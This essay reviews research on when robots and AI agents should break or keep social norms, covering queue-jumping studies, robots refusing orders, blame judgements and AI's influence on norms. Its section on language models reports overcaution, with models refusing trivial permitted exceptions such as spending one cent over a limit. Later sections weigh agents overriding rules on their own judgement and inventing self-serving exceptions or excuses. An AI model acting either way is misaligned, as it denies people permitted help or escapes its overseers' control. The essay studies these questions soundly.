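The norm may not apply. A customer eating soup drops his spoon and asks the cashier for another without waiting in line. The line is for people who want to order, so he arguably breaks no rule.

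Another concern may outweigh the norm. For example, a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar jumps the line, and the others wait a little longer so that she doesn't collapse.

Following the norm may defeat its purpose. People line up so that the cashier can serve them quickly and in a fair order. If the technician who came to fix the oven has to wait behind five people who want hot sandwiches, the cashier can't serve any of them.

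Finally, the norm itself may be wrong. If a deli's custom is to serve white customers before everyone else, nobody needs an emergency to justify ignoring it.

What people have to answer for depends on which of these reasons they acted on. The man with the soup owes nobody an apology. The diabetic woman should at least explain herself, because the rule against cutting in still holds and her exception took up other people's time. The technician's case is a reason to amend the rule, and if a norm is wrong, that is a reason to oppose it, which raises the question of who may change a norm. A care robot has to know which reason it is acting on. If it gives a painkiller without permission because the patient's pain outweighs the rule, it should report the dose, but it might not do so if it has decided that the rule didn't apply.

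### What people think of queue-jumpers

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, used the cases of the spoon, the diabetic and the oven technician to study when people accept cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one place: a deli (12 scenarios), a line for a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). Participants answered yes or no when asked whether the person could cut in. They also rated how much cutting in would help or harm that person and the others in line, and how people would fare if everyone in the same situation did it.

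Participants' approval of cutting in line varied by degrees from one case to the next. They would have rejected every case if they had just applied the rule, and applying it only to people who wanted what the line was for would have split the cases into two clear groups. The worse participants thought cutting in would be for others, the less often they accepted it, and their answers about everyone doing the same were most closely related to their verdicts.

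The benefit to the person cutting in seemed to make no difference, but a designer shouldn't build a robot to ignore it. The diabetic woman's need for sugar seems to be the only reason anyone would let her through.

Participants also judged the airport differently from the other two places. Awad and colleagues think people sometimes apply a place's rule without weighing anything, and at other times work out the effects first. They propose a format for machines, the SEP-net, that allows both. The machine can judge directly from the facts of a scene, or first use them to estimate how each person would fare.

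In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) proposed that one way people decide whether an act is wrong is to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Psychologists call this "universalization". Asking what would happen if everyone actually did the act can give a different answer. Things would go badly if everyone became a dentist, but not if everyone felt free to become one.

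Participants in that study read exactly what would happen, for example that a village's fish would run out once seven people used a new kind of hook. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, tested whether people work out such consequences for themselves. They made a simple video game in which eight characters line up to collect water and carry it to their buckets. In each of 39 maps, one character leaves the line and heads straight for the water. Forty-nine people rated how acceptable this was, from −50 to +50, and another 50 rated how well things would go if everyone felt free to do it.

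Kwon and colleagues then measured the consequences of one character leaving the line with a welfare score, which is the number of steps this saves the whole group divided by the number of steps the last character takes when everyone stays. For universalization, a program sends all eight characters to the water by the shortest path, with each treating the others as obstacles, and calculates the same score for the result.

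Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group needs 400 steps in total when everyone stays in line, and the last character needs 80. If one character leaves and the total falls to 360, the welfare score is 40/80 = 0.5. If everyone leaves, they jam a narrow path and the total rises to 520, so the universalization score is −120/80 = −1.5. One character leaving the line improves the outcome, but in a map of this kind, participants thought a character acted wrongly when he slipped into a narrow path ahead of his turn.

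To predict people's ratings, Kwon and colleagues combined these two scores with three others. They then removed one factor at a time.

| Factors in the model | Correlation with people's average ratings |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.89 |
| Without universalization | 0.84 |
| Without total welfare | 0.85 |
| Without places that others lost in line | 0.83 |
| Without extra time that others took | 0.88 |
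| Without inequality between first and last | 0.87 |

Universalization raises the share of variation the model explains from about 70 to 79 per cent. Losing one's place in line matters about as much. But Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored the model on the same 39 maps, and the factors overlap so much that their separate weights mean little. In the fitted model, greater inequality even counts in favour of leaving the line.

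People also differ in how they judge. Universalization helped predict the ratings of 64 per cent of participants, and total welfare helped predict the ratings of 51 per cent. No participant thought leaving the line was always wrong.

If one robot makes an exception to a norm, other robots with the same software will probably make it too. Asking "What if everyone did the same?" may therefore predict what the robots will do, whereas a person who asks it is usually imagining something unlikely. If one delivery robot in a hospital skips the queue for the lift, a few visitors wait half a minute longer. If all forty of the hospital's robots do it, the visitors may have to take the stairs.

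The answer also depends on how the robot describes its exception. If anyone in a hurry could skip the queue, the queue would break down, but it would hardly matter if the exception covered only robots carrying Ms Jones's lunch on a Tuesday. A robot could therefore justify any exception by describing it narrowly enough.

### Language models that refuse to spend a penny more

*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) used 403 people's judgements of queue-jumping in four places to test whether language models could predict when people would allow it. According to *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025), the models of the time did about as well as chance. They often predicted that people would always allow an exception or never allow one.

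DiSorbo and colleagues studied what models would decide for themselves. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and six degrees of departure from it, and put them to 13 models and 303 people in the United States. In one scenario, a friend asks the shopper to buy flour for a birthday cake and pay no more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 per cent of people would buy it, but the models mostly refused. In another, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. Most people (72.7 per cent) would process the return, but OpenAI's o1 refused it because of the shirt's condition.

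People also responded to the size of the exception. When a customer lived 15 miles outside a delivery area, 90.6 per cent of people refused to deliver, but when the customer lived 0.01 miles outside, 59.6 per cent agreed. The models refused almost regardless of the distance. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree, and less often than Google's Gemini models in 48.

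Some of this gap comes from the models' consistency rather than their strictness. DiSorbo and colleagues ran most of the models on a setting that makes their answers nearly uniform, and where people split 60 to 40, a model that always sides with the majority differs from them by 40 percentage points. Consistency can't explain the gap in the flour case, though, because nine in ten people agreed about it.

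Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory hardly helped. When GPT-4o was told to judge by consequences, it refused to buy the flour because the extra cent might upset the friend. When it was told to think about virtue, it called the purchase a minor breach of integrity. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o-mini's average gap from people only slightly, from 45.3 to 40.6 points.

Further training worked much better. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between how often the model refused and how often people did.

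| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with their explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues emphasise the value of explanations, but their table supports this only for GPT-4o, which learned more from 50 explained answers than from 303 unexplained ones. Gemini did slightly better without explanations. Training on one scenario carried over to others, which is the most useful result. The researchers checked whether the models had just learned to refuse less often, and concluded that they hadn't.

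It is less clear that a company should want its agents to match these survey participants. Participants don't have to explain a refund to a manager, and DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals may keep closer to policy. The models tested are also old. Everyone had to answer yes or no, although a sensible shopper could have phoned the friend.

Greater flexibility could also make other failures worse. The *NormAct* test showed that newer models often miss norms that nobody mentions. So a model can be too strict about a written policy and too careless about an unwritten norm, and training it to be more flexible in general would help only with the strictness.

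### Refusing an order

An agent may also have to choose between keeping a norm and obeying a person. *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, by Briggs and Scheutz, describes early work on a robot that can reject an instruction and explain why. According to EEJournal's *Researchers teaching robots how to best reject orders from humans*, the work starts from the idea in linguistics that a request has "felicity conditions", which must hold for it to make sense. The obvious ones are knowing how to carry out an order and being able to do so. Briggs explains in Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* that accepting an order should depend on more than these two.

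Whether the robot obeys also depends on its relationship to the speaker and the harm that obeying would do. The robot can even refuse an order that would damage it. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that this reverses the order of two of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put obedience above self-preservation.

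Checking the conditions separately lets the robot give a useful answer. It might have to turn down a resident's request for tea because it doesn't know where the teapot is, its arm is broken, or a nurse has told it not to give her hot drinks. If the robot tells her the real reason, she knows whether to point out the teapot, wait for a repair or talk to the nurse. If it blamed its arm to avoid an argument, she would wait for a repair that wouldn't help.

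How a robot words a refusal also matters, as Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in a review of when and how robots should reject commands. If a robot lectures people about minor things, such as a second biscuit, they will probably have stopped listening when it objects to something serious, such as a second dose of medicine.

### Whom people blame

A robot can't avoid blame by doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report three studies of a dilemma in which four people will die unless someone sacrifices one other person. Participants blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but they blamed a robot more for doing nothing.

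People do not always want robots to save the greater number of lives. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a robot had to choose whom to rescue after an accident and could not opt to do nothing. People judged it more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. The eight experiments had 3,752 participants, and the pattern appeared again in a web survey of about 19,000.

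Other experiments found no special standard for machines. In Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame?*, people blamed agents more for violating a norm than for conforming to it, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. -- 

In a third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A company might therefore escape some blame when its robot breaks a norm, although only the company can pay for the damage.

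What the robot says afterwards also affects how people judge it. Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, compared explanations, which tell people why a robot acted, with justifications, which also tell them what norms and values the action upheld. In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications did more than explanations to reduce disapproval and restore trust, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular act and still respect its general ability to make decisions.

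The care robot explains its action when it says, "I gave her the drug because she was in pain." To justify the action, it would add that it puts relief from severe pain above the rule about getting permission when it can't reach anyone to ask.

These results would help a robot that makes excuses as much as an honest one. GPT-4o found a principle for refusing to spend an extra cent under every ethical theory it had to use, and could presumably have found one for spending it too. People should therefore want facts they can check, such as when the robot tried to call the supervisor.

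### Between obeying every rule and trusting the robot

An agent that never breaks a norm will do harm in cases nobody foresaw, but one that makes its own exceptions may do more. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a care robot meets 1,000 situations in which a rule applies, and that in ten of them keeping the rule does 50 points of harm each. A robot that always keeps the rule does 500 points of harm in total.

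A second robot uses its judgement. It recognises nine of the ten real exceptions, but it also mistakes 3 per cent of the other 990 situations for exceptions, and each of these mistakes does 20 points of harm. The exception it misses does 50 points of harm and the 30 or so false exceptions do about 594, for a total of about 644. This is worse than the rigid robot's total, even though the second robot judges 97 per cent of situations correctly. To do less harm than the rigid robot, it would have to mistake fewer than about 2.3 per cent of ordinary situations for exceptions.

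A third robot has the same judgement but asks a nurse before it breaks the rule. If each question takes 1 point's worth of her time and she always answers correctly, the total falls to about 89 points.

Real mistakes would also be less random than these. Once customers learn that an agent refunds torn shirts, some will tear their shirts. And an agent that finishes a task sooner or scores better by making an exception has a reason to find one.

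Asking is one of several options between keeping a rule and quietly breaking it.

| Option | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Someone with authority who answers in time | Nobody answers, or people approve everything because the agent asks so often |
| Wait | Harm that grows slowly | The delay is what does the harm |
| Refuse openly | Another way for the person to get help | The agent is the only help there is |
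| Do something reversible | Reliable knowledge of what it can undo | The act reveals a secret or gives someone a drug |
| Act, then report | A record the agent can't alter, and someone who reads it | Nobody can repair the damage by then |

The shopper could ask the store to hold the flour, then call the friend. The customer service agent could ask for a photograph of the torn shirt and pass the case to a person. In both cases the agent can avoid a bad refusal without claiming a general right to ignore the policy.

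The robot with the painkiller has fewer options, because it can't take back a dose and its patient suffers while it waits. It may have to act and report, so the quality of its report matters. Before it gives the drug, it should record which rule it is about to break, why, and what else it has tried. If it wrote its reasons afterwards, it could adjust them to fit the outcome.

Someone also has to compare the reports with one another. If the robot has reported the same breach forty times and nobody has objected or amended the rule, the robot is in effect following a new rule that neither patients nor staff have agreed to.

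## Whose norms should a machine follow, and what if they are bad?

Suppose a care home resident asks a robot for a glass of wine. Somebody could object whether the robot pours it or refuses. The company that runs the home doesn't let its staff pour alcohol, but nurses' professional norms favour respecting an adult's choices, and the law of the country lets the resident drink if she can decide for herself.

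People belong to overlapping groups too, and some institutions settle which group decides what. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell note that under the American constitution, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination law. Similarly, the law might let the resident decide whether to drink and the company decide who pours. The robot could then refuse to pour the wine but fetch someone who is allowed to.

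The robot can use this to decide whose norm takes priority, but not whether that norm is good. A norm has descriptive authority if a group enforces it, and moral authority if people ought to follow it. In the deli that serves white customers first, a machine with perfect normative competence would quickly learn the custom and predict exactly who would object if someone broke it. If the machine served a black customer in her turn, its sanction regret would go up.

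Hadfield and her co-authors would not accept this result, because they want AI agents to support a democratic order, whose institutions respect everyone's equal worth and answer to the people they govern. But they add this moral requirement to their theory. The theory explains how groups coordinate punishment, and it applies equally to a segregated town and a fair one, so we can't decide which norms a machine ought to follow just by detecting which ones people enforce.

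### Norms that some people choose for others

*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) criticises roboticists for assuming that norms represent good behaviour. Most of its seven objections are to following norms uncritically, and one is to following a fixed set of norms. None shows that robots shouldn't follow norms at all.

Coggins and Steinert begin with bias. Suppose a western European company asks people in the service industry how a receptionist should behave, then builds a robot that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces. Most visitors take off their sunglasses or scarves, but some Muslim women refuse for religious reasons. (Coggins and Steinert mention the hijab, but it leaves the face uncovered, so the example fits a niqab better.) The company followed a local norm without checking who didn't share it. It could consult a wider range of people,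 and it could have the robot follow a norm without enforcing it on visitors. But if security staff need to see faces, wider consultation will reveal the conflict earlier but won't resolve it.

The second objection is paternalism. A robot that ignores any command containing a swear word makes its users follow a norm that somebody else chose, and a medical robot might likewise order patients to lose weight. This objection applies to robots that impose norms on users, but a robot can follow a norm without imposing it, for example by not swearing itself while still answering a user who swears. The distinction is less clear in a shared lounge, where other people may not want to hear the swearing.

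Designers could avoid paternalism by letting users vote, but this leads to the third objection, the tyranny of the majority. If 51 per cent of users want a norm and 49 per cent don't, almost half of them will think the robot behaves badly. A group so evenly split hardly has a shared norm, so for something like a greeting, the robot can treat each person as that person prefers. Large majorities are more dangerous. Most white Americans supported racial segregation for much of the country's history, and a robot that learned its norms from them would have upheld it. This is a powerful objection to following norms uncritically, and the best reply is to set limits that no vote can remove.

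### Norms that people keep without wanting to

Asking people which norms they support also fails if they hide their views. In the studies that Coggins and Steinert describe, many students disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they thought their friends approved of it, and white Americans in the 1970s overestimated how many other white people wanted strict segregation. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. A robot that watched what people did would also wrongly conclude that they support the norm, because people who privately disagree with it still comply. Whenever the robot complied, it would give those people false evidence that everyone else approved.

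A machine may be well placed to correct this, because it could ask every resident the same question in private and publish the totals. If 70 out of 100 disliked a custom, publishing that result would probably do more to end it than one resident's refusal to follow it. Coggins and Steinert suggest focus groups, but people who are afraid of their neighbours' opinions may not be frank in front of them. Until the residents find out what the others think, the robot still has to take the old norm into account, because people will keep sanctioning breaches of it.

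People may also openly reject a norm and still follow it out of habit, which Coggins and Steinert call a path of least resistance. At a company whose staff sincerely believe in equal treatment, people may still pay less attention to instructions from women. If designers ask these employees for advice, they may recommend a masculine voice for a robot that gives orders and a feminine voice for one that helps. This is another reason to avoid uncritical compliance. The advice conflicts with what the staff say they believe, so the designers can reject it without bringing in outside values. But they should expect complaints from people who dislike taking orders from a feminine voice without realising why.

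### Norms that go out of date

Only the objection about outdated norms counts against fixed norms. Many Europeans gave up shaking hands within weeks when COVID-19 arrived, and a robot that kept offering its hand would have alarmed them. Norms learned from old texts can also be outdated. Researchers have trained models of acceptable behaviour on children's stories, and Coggins and Steinert note that stories only ten or twenty years old may contain parenting norms that have gone out of fashion. A language model trained on decades of text has presumably learned many more outdated norms.

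Coggins and Steinert recommend updating the robot as norms change, but the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it. Twenty years ago, an office worker dressed like Steve Jobs or Mark Zuckerberg would have seemed not to understand what was expected of him. A robot could update too slowly and help preserve a norm that people are abandoning, or update too quickly and be rude. People make both mistakes, so the risk of making them isn't a reason for robots to avoid following norms.

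The last objection is that robots change norms just by being there. Even if a nurse-like robot had a perfect bedside manner, patients would have to learn not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses would have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for too long. Everyone might gradually come to accept care from a machine. In a 2019 YouGov survey that Coggins and Steinert cite, more than half of voice assistant users reported being rude to their assistants, and other researchers worry that this habit carries over to conversations with people.

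This concern comes closest to an objection to norm-following robots as such, but it applies to any robot in such a role. A robot without manners would also change the ward, probably for the worse. The concern is a good reason to ask patients and nurses before bringing in the robot, and to be willing to remove it. Coggins and Steinert still want researchers to keep building robots that follow norms.

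### Freezing norms and shifting them

People often change a norm by breaking it. As *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains, researchers often model such changes with a tipping point, a level of adoption after which the new norm spreads by itself.

Suppose that 100 people in an office write formal emails, and that each will switch to an informal style once more than a quarter of the emails they receive are informal (the numbers are invented). If 30 people become informal, the rest will follow. Now suppose the office also has 50 AI agents, which each send as many emails as a person does and always keep to the established style. The same 30 people send only 20 per cent of the emails, so the others stay formal. The agents could also change a norm that nobody in the office wanted to change. If a software update makes all 50 informal, a third of the emails become informal overnight,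 and people start to copy them.

Designers could reduce both risks by having agents ignore other agents when inferring norms. Agents could also follow changes in norms instead of leading them, and avoid rebuking people who depart from a harmless custom. Labelling the agents may not be enough to stop people from copying them. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people played ten rounds of a public goods game with a programmed fourth player, labelled as either human or AI. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label did not. The players saw only anonymous totals, though, so a label might matter more when people can see who did what.

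### Evidence that AI changes what people do

The experiment closest to the office example is in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Groups of 24 players, some people and some AI agents, played 40 rounds of a description game. In each round, players formed random pairs, and both partners described the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's descriptions and a similarity score.

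| Share of AI agents | Similarity of the group's final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped people agree, but agents hindered agreement when they made up a third or a half of the group. At 75 per cent, the group agreed again but adopted the agents' wording. The group with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with many preferred "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in the group with many agents also agreed less with the final description, even though they had adopted it.

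Chen and colleagues report that when a third of the players were agents, the agents contributed 60.7 per cent of the final vocabulary. This score adjusts for the number of agents, so equal influence would give 50 per cent, and each agent contributed roughly one and a half times as much as each person. Judging by the sample sizes, several of the main comparisons seem to have used only one group at each share of agents, so chance may explain part of the pattern. All the agents came from one family of models. The game also tests conventions rather than norms that people enforce, since nobody disapproves of a player who sees a triangle instead of a rabbit.

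A single conversation with an AI can also affect what people care about, at least briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people with real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told not to recommend a decision or promote any value. Others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Compared with the readers, those who had chatted gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a values questionnaire (d = 0.37 to 0.51). By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The study doesn't show the effect of having such conversations every day.

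There is also evidence that AI spreads one culture's way of doing things. In an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, AI writing suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*). AI may be shifting professional standards too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that peer reviews written by language models are already affecting the criteria scientific papers must meet, including papers whose authors didn't use AI.

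Evidence for freezing is weaker. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, which entrenches those beliefs. In records of real conversations, the range of concepts in people's messages narrowed after new GPT versions were released and stayed narrower. That fits the hypothesis, but the range may also have narrowed because different people used the new versions or because people used them for different tasks. None of these studies shows that AI has permanently changed a norm that people enforce, but they give designers good reason to watch for such changes.

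### Panels that answer machines' questions

Hadfield and her co-authors propose new bodies, called Model Specification Institutions, to tell agents what a community accepts. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a specification document and produce examples for training. An agent that was still unsure while it worked could put a question to a jury or to a model that predicts what a jury would decide. Democratic procedures would determine how members are selected, so AI developers could not choose them.

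The test cases involve the retailer's purchasing agent. In one, a local official urges the agent to drop a supplier. A retailers' association could set up an institution whose document tells agents to resist political pressure, and this would be enough if the supplier had only opposed the official's re-election. If the official accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent needs to know whether a court has found any. If the supplier has insulted a wealthy resident, a jury might have to decide whether dropping the supplier would uphold civility or give the rich special treatment.

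In another case, a supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants to be paid before it delivers again. A state-run institution could confirm that the court order exists, but how quickly a decent firm should pay would be harder to establish.

The institution would be most useful when a supplier's salesperson makes negative remarks about a racial group or a political party. One community might want the agent to reject the supplier for remarks about race but not for remarks about politics. Another might treat both as free speech, and a third might reject anyone who is abusive, so the agent has to ask. The institution would be least useful when a supplier that keeps delivering late offers to send money to the agent's own cryptocurrency wallet, because an agent that needs a jury to tell it not to take bribes has a more serious problem than missing information.

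Control is a problem in all these cases. A retailers' association represents retailers, so the suppliers whose business is at stake may have no say, and a retailer that dislikes the answers can leave. A state-run institution could bind everyone, but a government that captured it could direct every agent at once. Hadfield and her co-authors see ordinary people's refusal to go along with unlawful orders as a protection against governments that erode democracy. Agents that took all their answers from one official source would weaken that protection.

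Juries would also struggle to keep up. Suppose agents ask a million questions a day and juries can hear 100 (these numbers are also invented). A model would have to predict nearly all the answers, and if it matched the juries 95 per cent of the time, it would still give about 50,000 wrong answers a day. Many of these would probably concern new situations or small groups, where the model had few real verdicts to learn from.

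Juries don't protect minorities by themselves either. If 5 per cent of a population belongs to a minority, about 54 per cent of randomly chosen juries of 12 will have no member from it, and on the rest the other jurors can still outvote minority members. Protection has to come from rights that limit what a jury may decide and from a way to appeal, as in ordinary law.

### What people could justify to one another

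*Full-Stack Alignment* offers a test for norms based on contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that sound norms are those that people could justify to one another. An agent would imagine the people affected bargaining over a norm, and would consider what would happen if everyone acted in the same way. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) sets out the underlying proposal, which aims to stop one party from imposing its views on others and lets a machine use quicker approximations when it can't work through the full negotiation.

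For example, an AI moderator that enforces a ban on slurs might remove posts in which members of a minority use a slur they have reclaimed as a mark of their identity. The moderator would struggle to justify the removal to them, because the ban presumably exists to protect them. Likewise, nobody could justify the deli's custom to the customers who have to wait. The company with the robot receptionist might be able to justify an identity check to a woman who covers her face, especially if a female employee did it in private. But it could not justify asking her to uncover her face just because most visitors show theirs.

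A robot still has to learn arbitrary norms, such as which armchair to leave free, from the residents, because the test can't determine them. It can then use the test to decide which local norms to refuse.

The main weakness is that an imagined agreement isn't consent. The machine also has to predict accurately what other people would accept. Rahman and colleagues review many studies in which the values of commercial language models resembled those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. When such a model predicts what a Muslim visitor would accept, it may instead be describing what a Western visitor would accept.

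It would be safer to ask real people. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviewed Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people who began by citing the Bible came to focus on whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another, and the researchers combined these judgements to find the values the group considered wisest. Of a representative sample, 89 per cent agreed the process and outcome were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

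That result is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but the remaining 11 per cent may include the people who most need protection. People also approve of a general value more easily than of a rule they have to live under. *Full-Stack Alignment* itself describes such approaches as still mostly theoretical.

The paper suggests that the public could keep pace with AI through AI representatives, which would negotiate for them using a record of what people value. In its example, a company plans a project that would displace many people, and its AI obtains the permits before they can respond. An AI representative might object in time, but the people it represented would have little chance to correct it. A compulsory delay before the permits take effect would be simpler and would let the residents speak for themselves.

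Both proposals would help a robot in the care home where the staff ignore a resident who calls out at night. The staff could hardly justify this to her, and a panel that included residents would be unlikely to approve it. The robot should go to her when she calls and report the problem to someone outside the night shift. It has much weaker grounds for rebuking the staff over a harmless custom just because it has thought of a better one. If the robot mistakenly refuses to follow a norm, people can argue with it and still follow the norm themselves, but they have to live with its mistake if it enforces a norm of its own.
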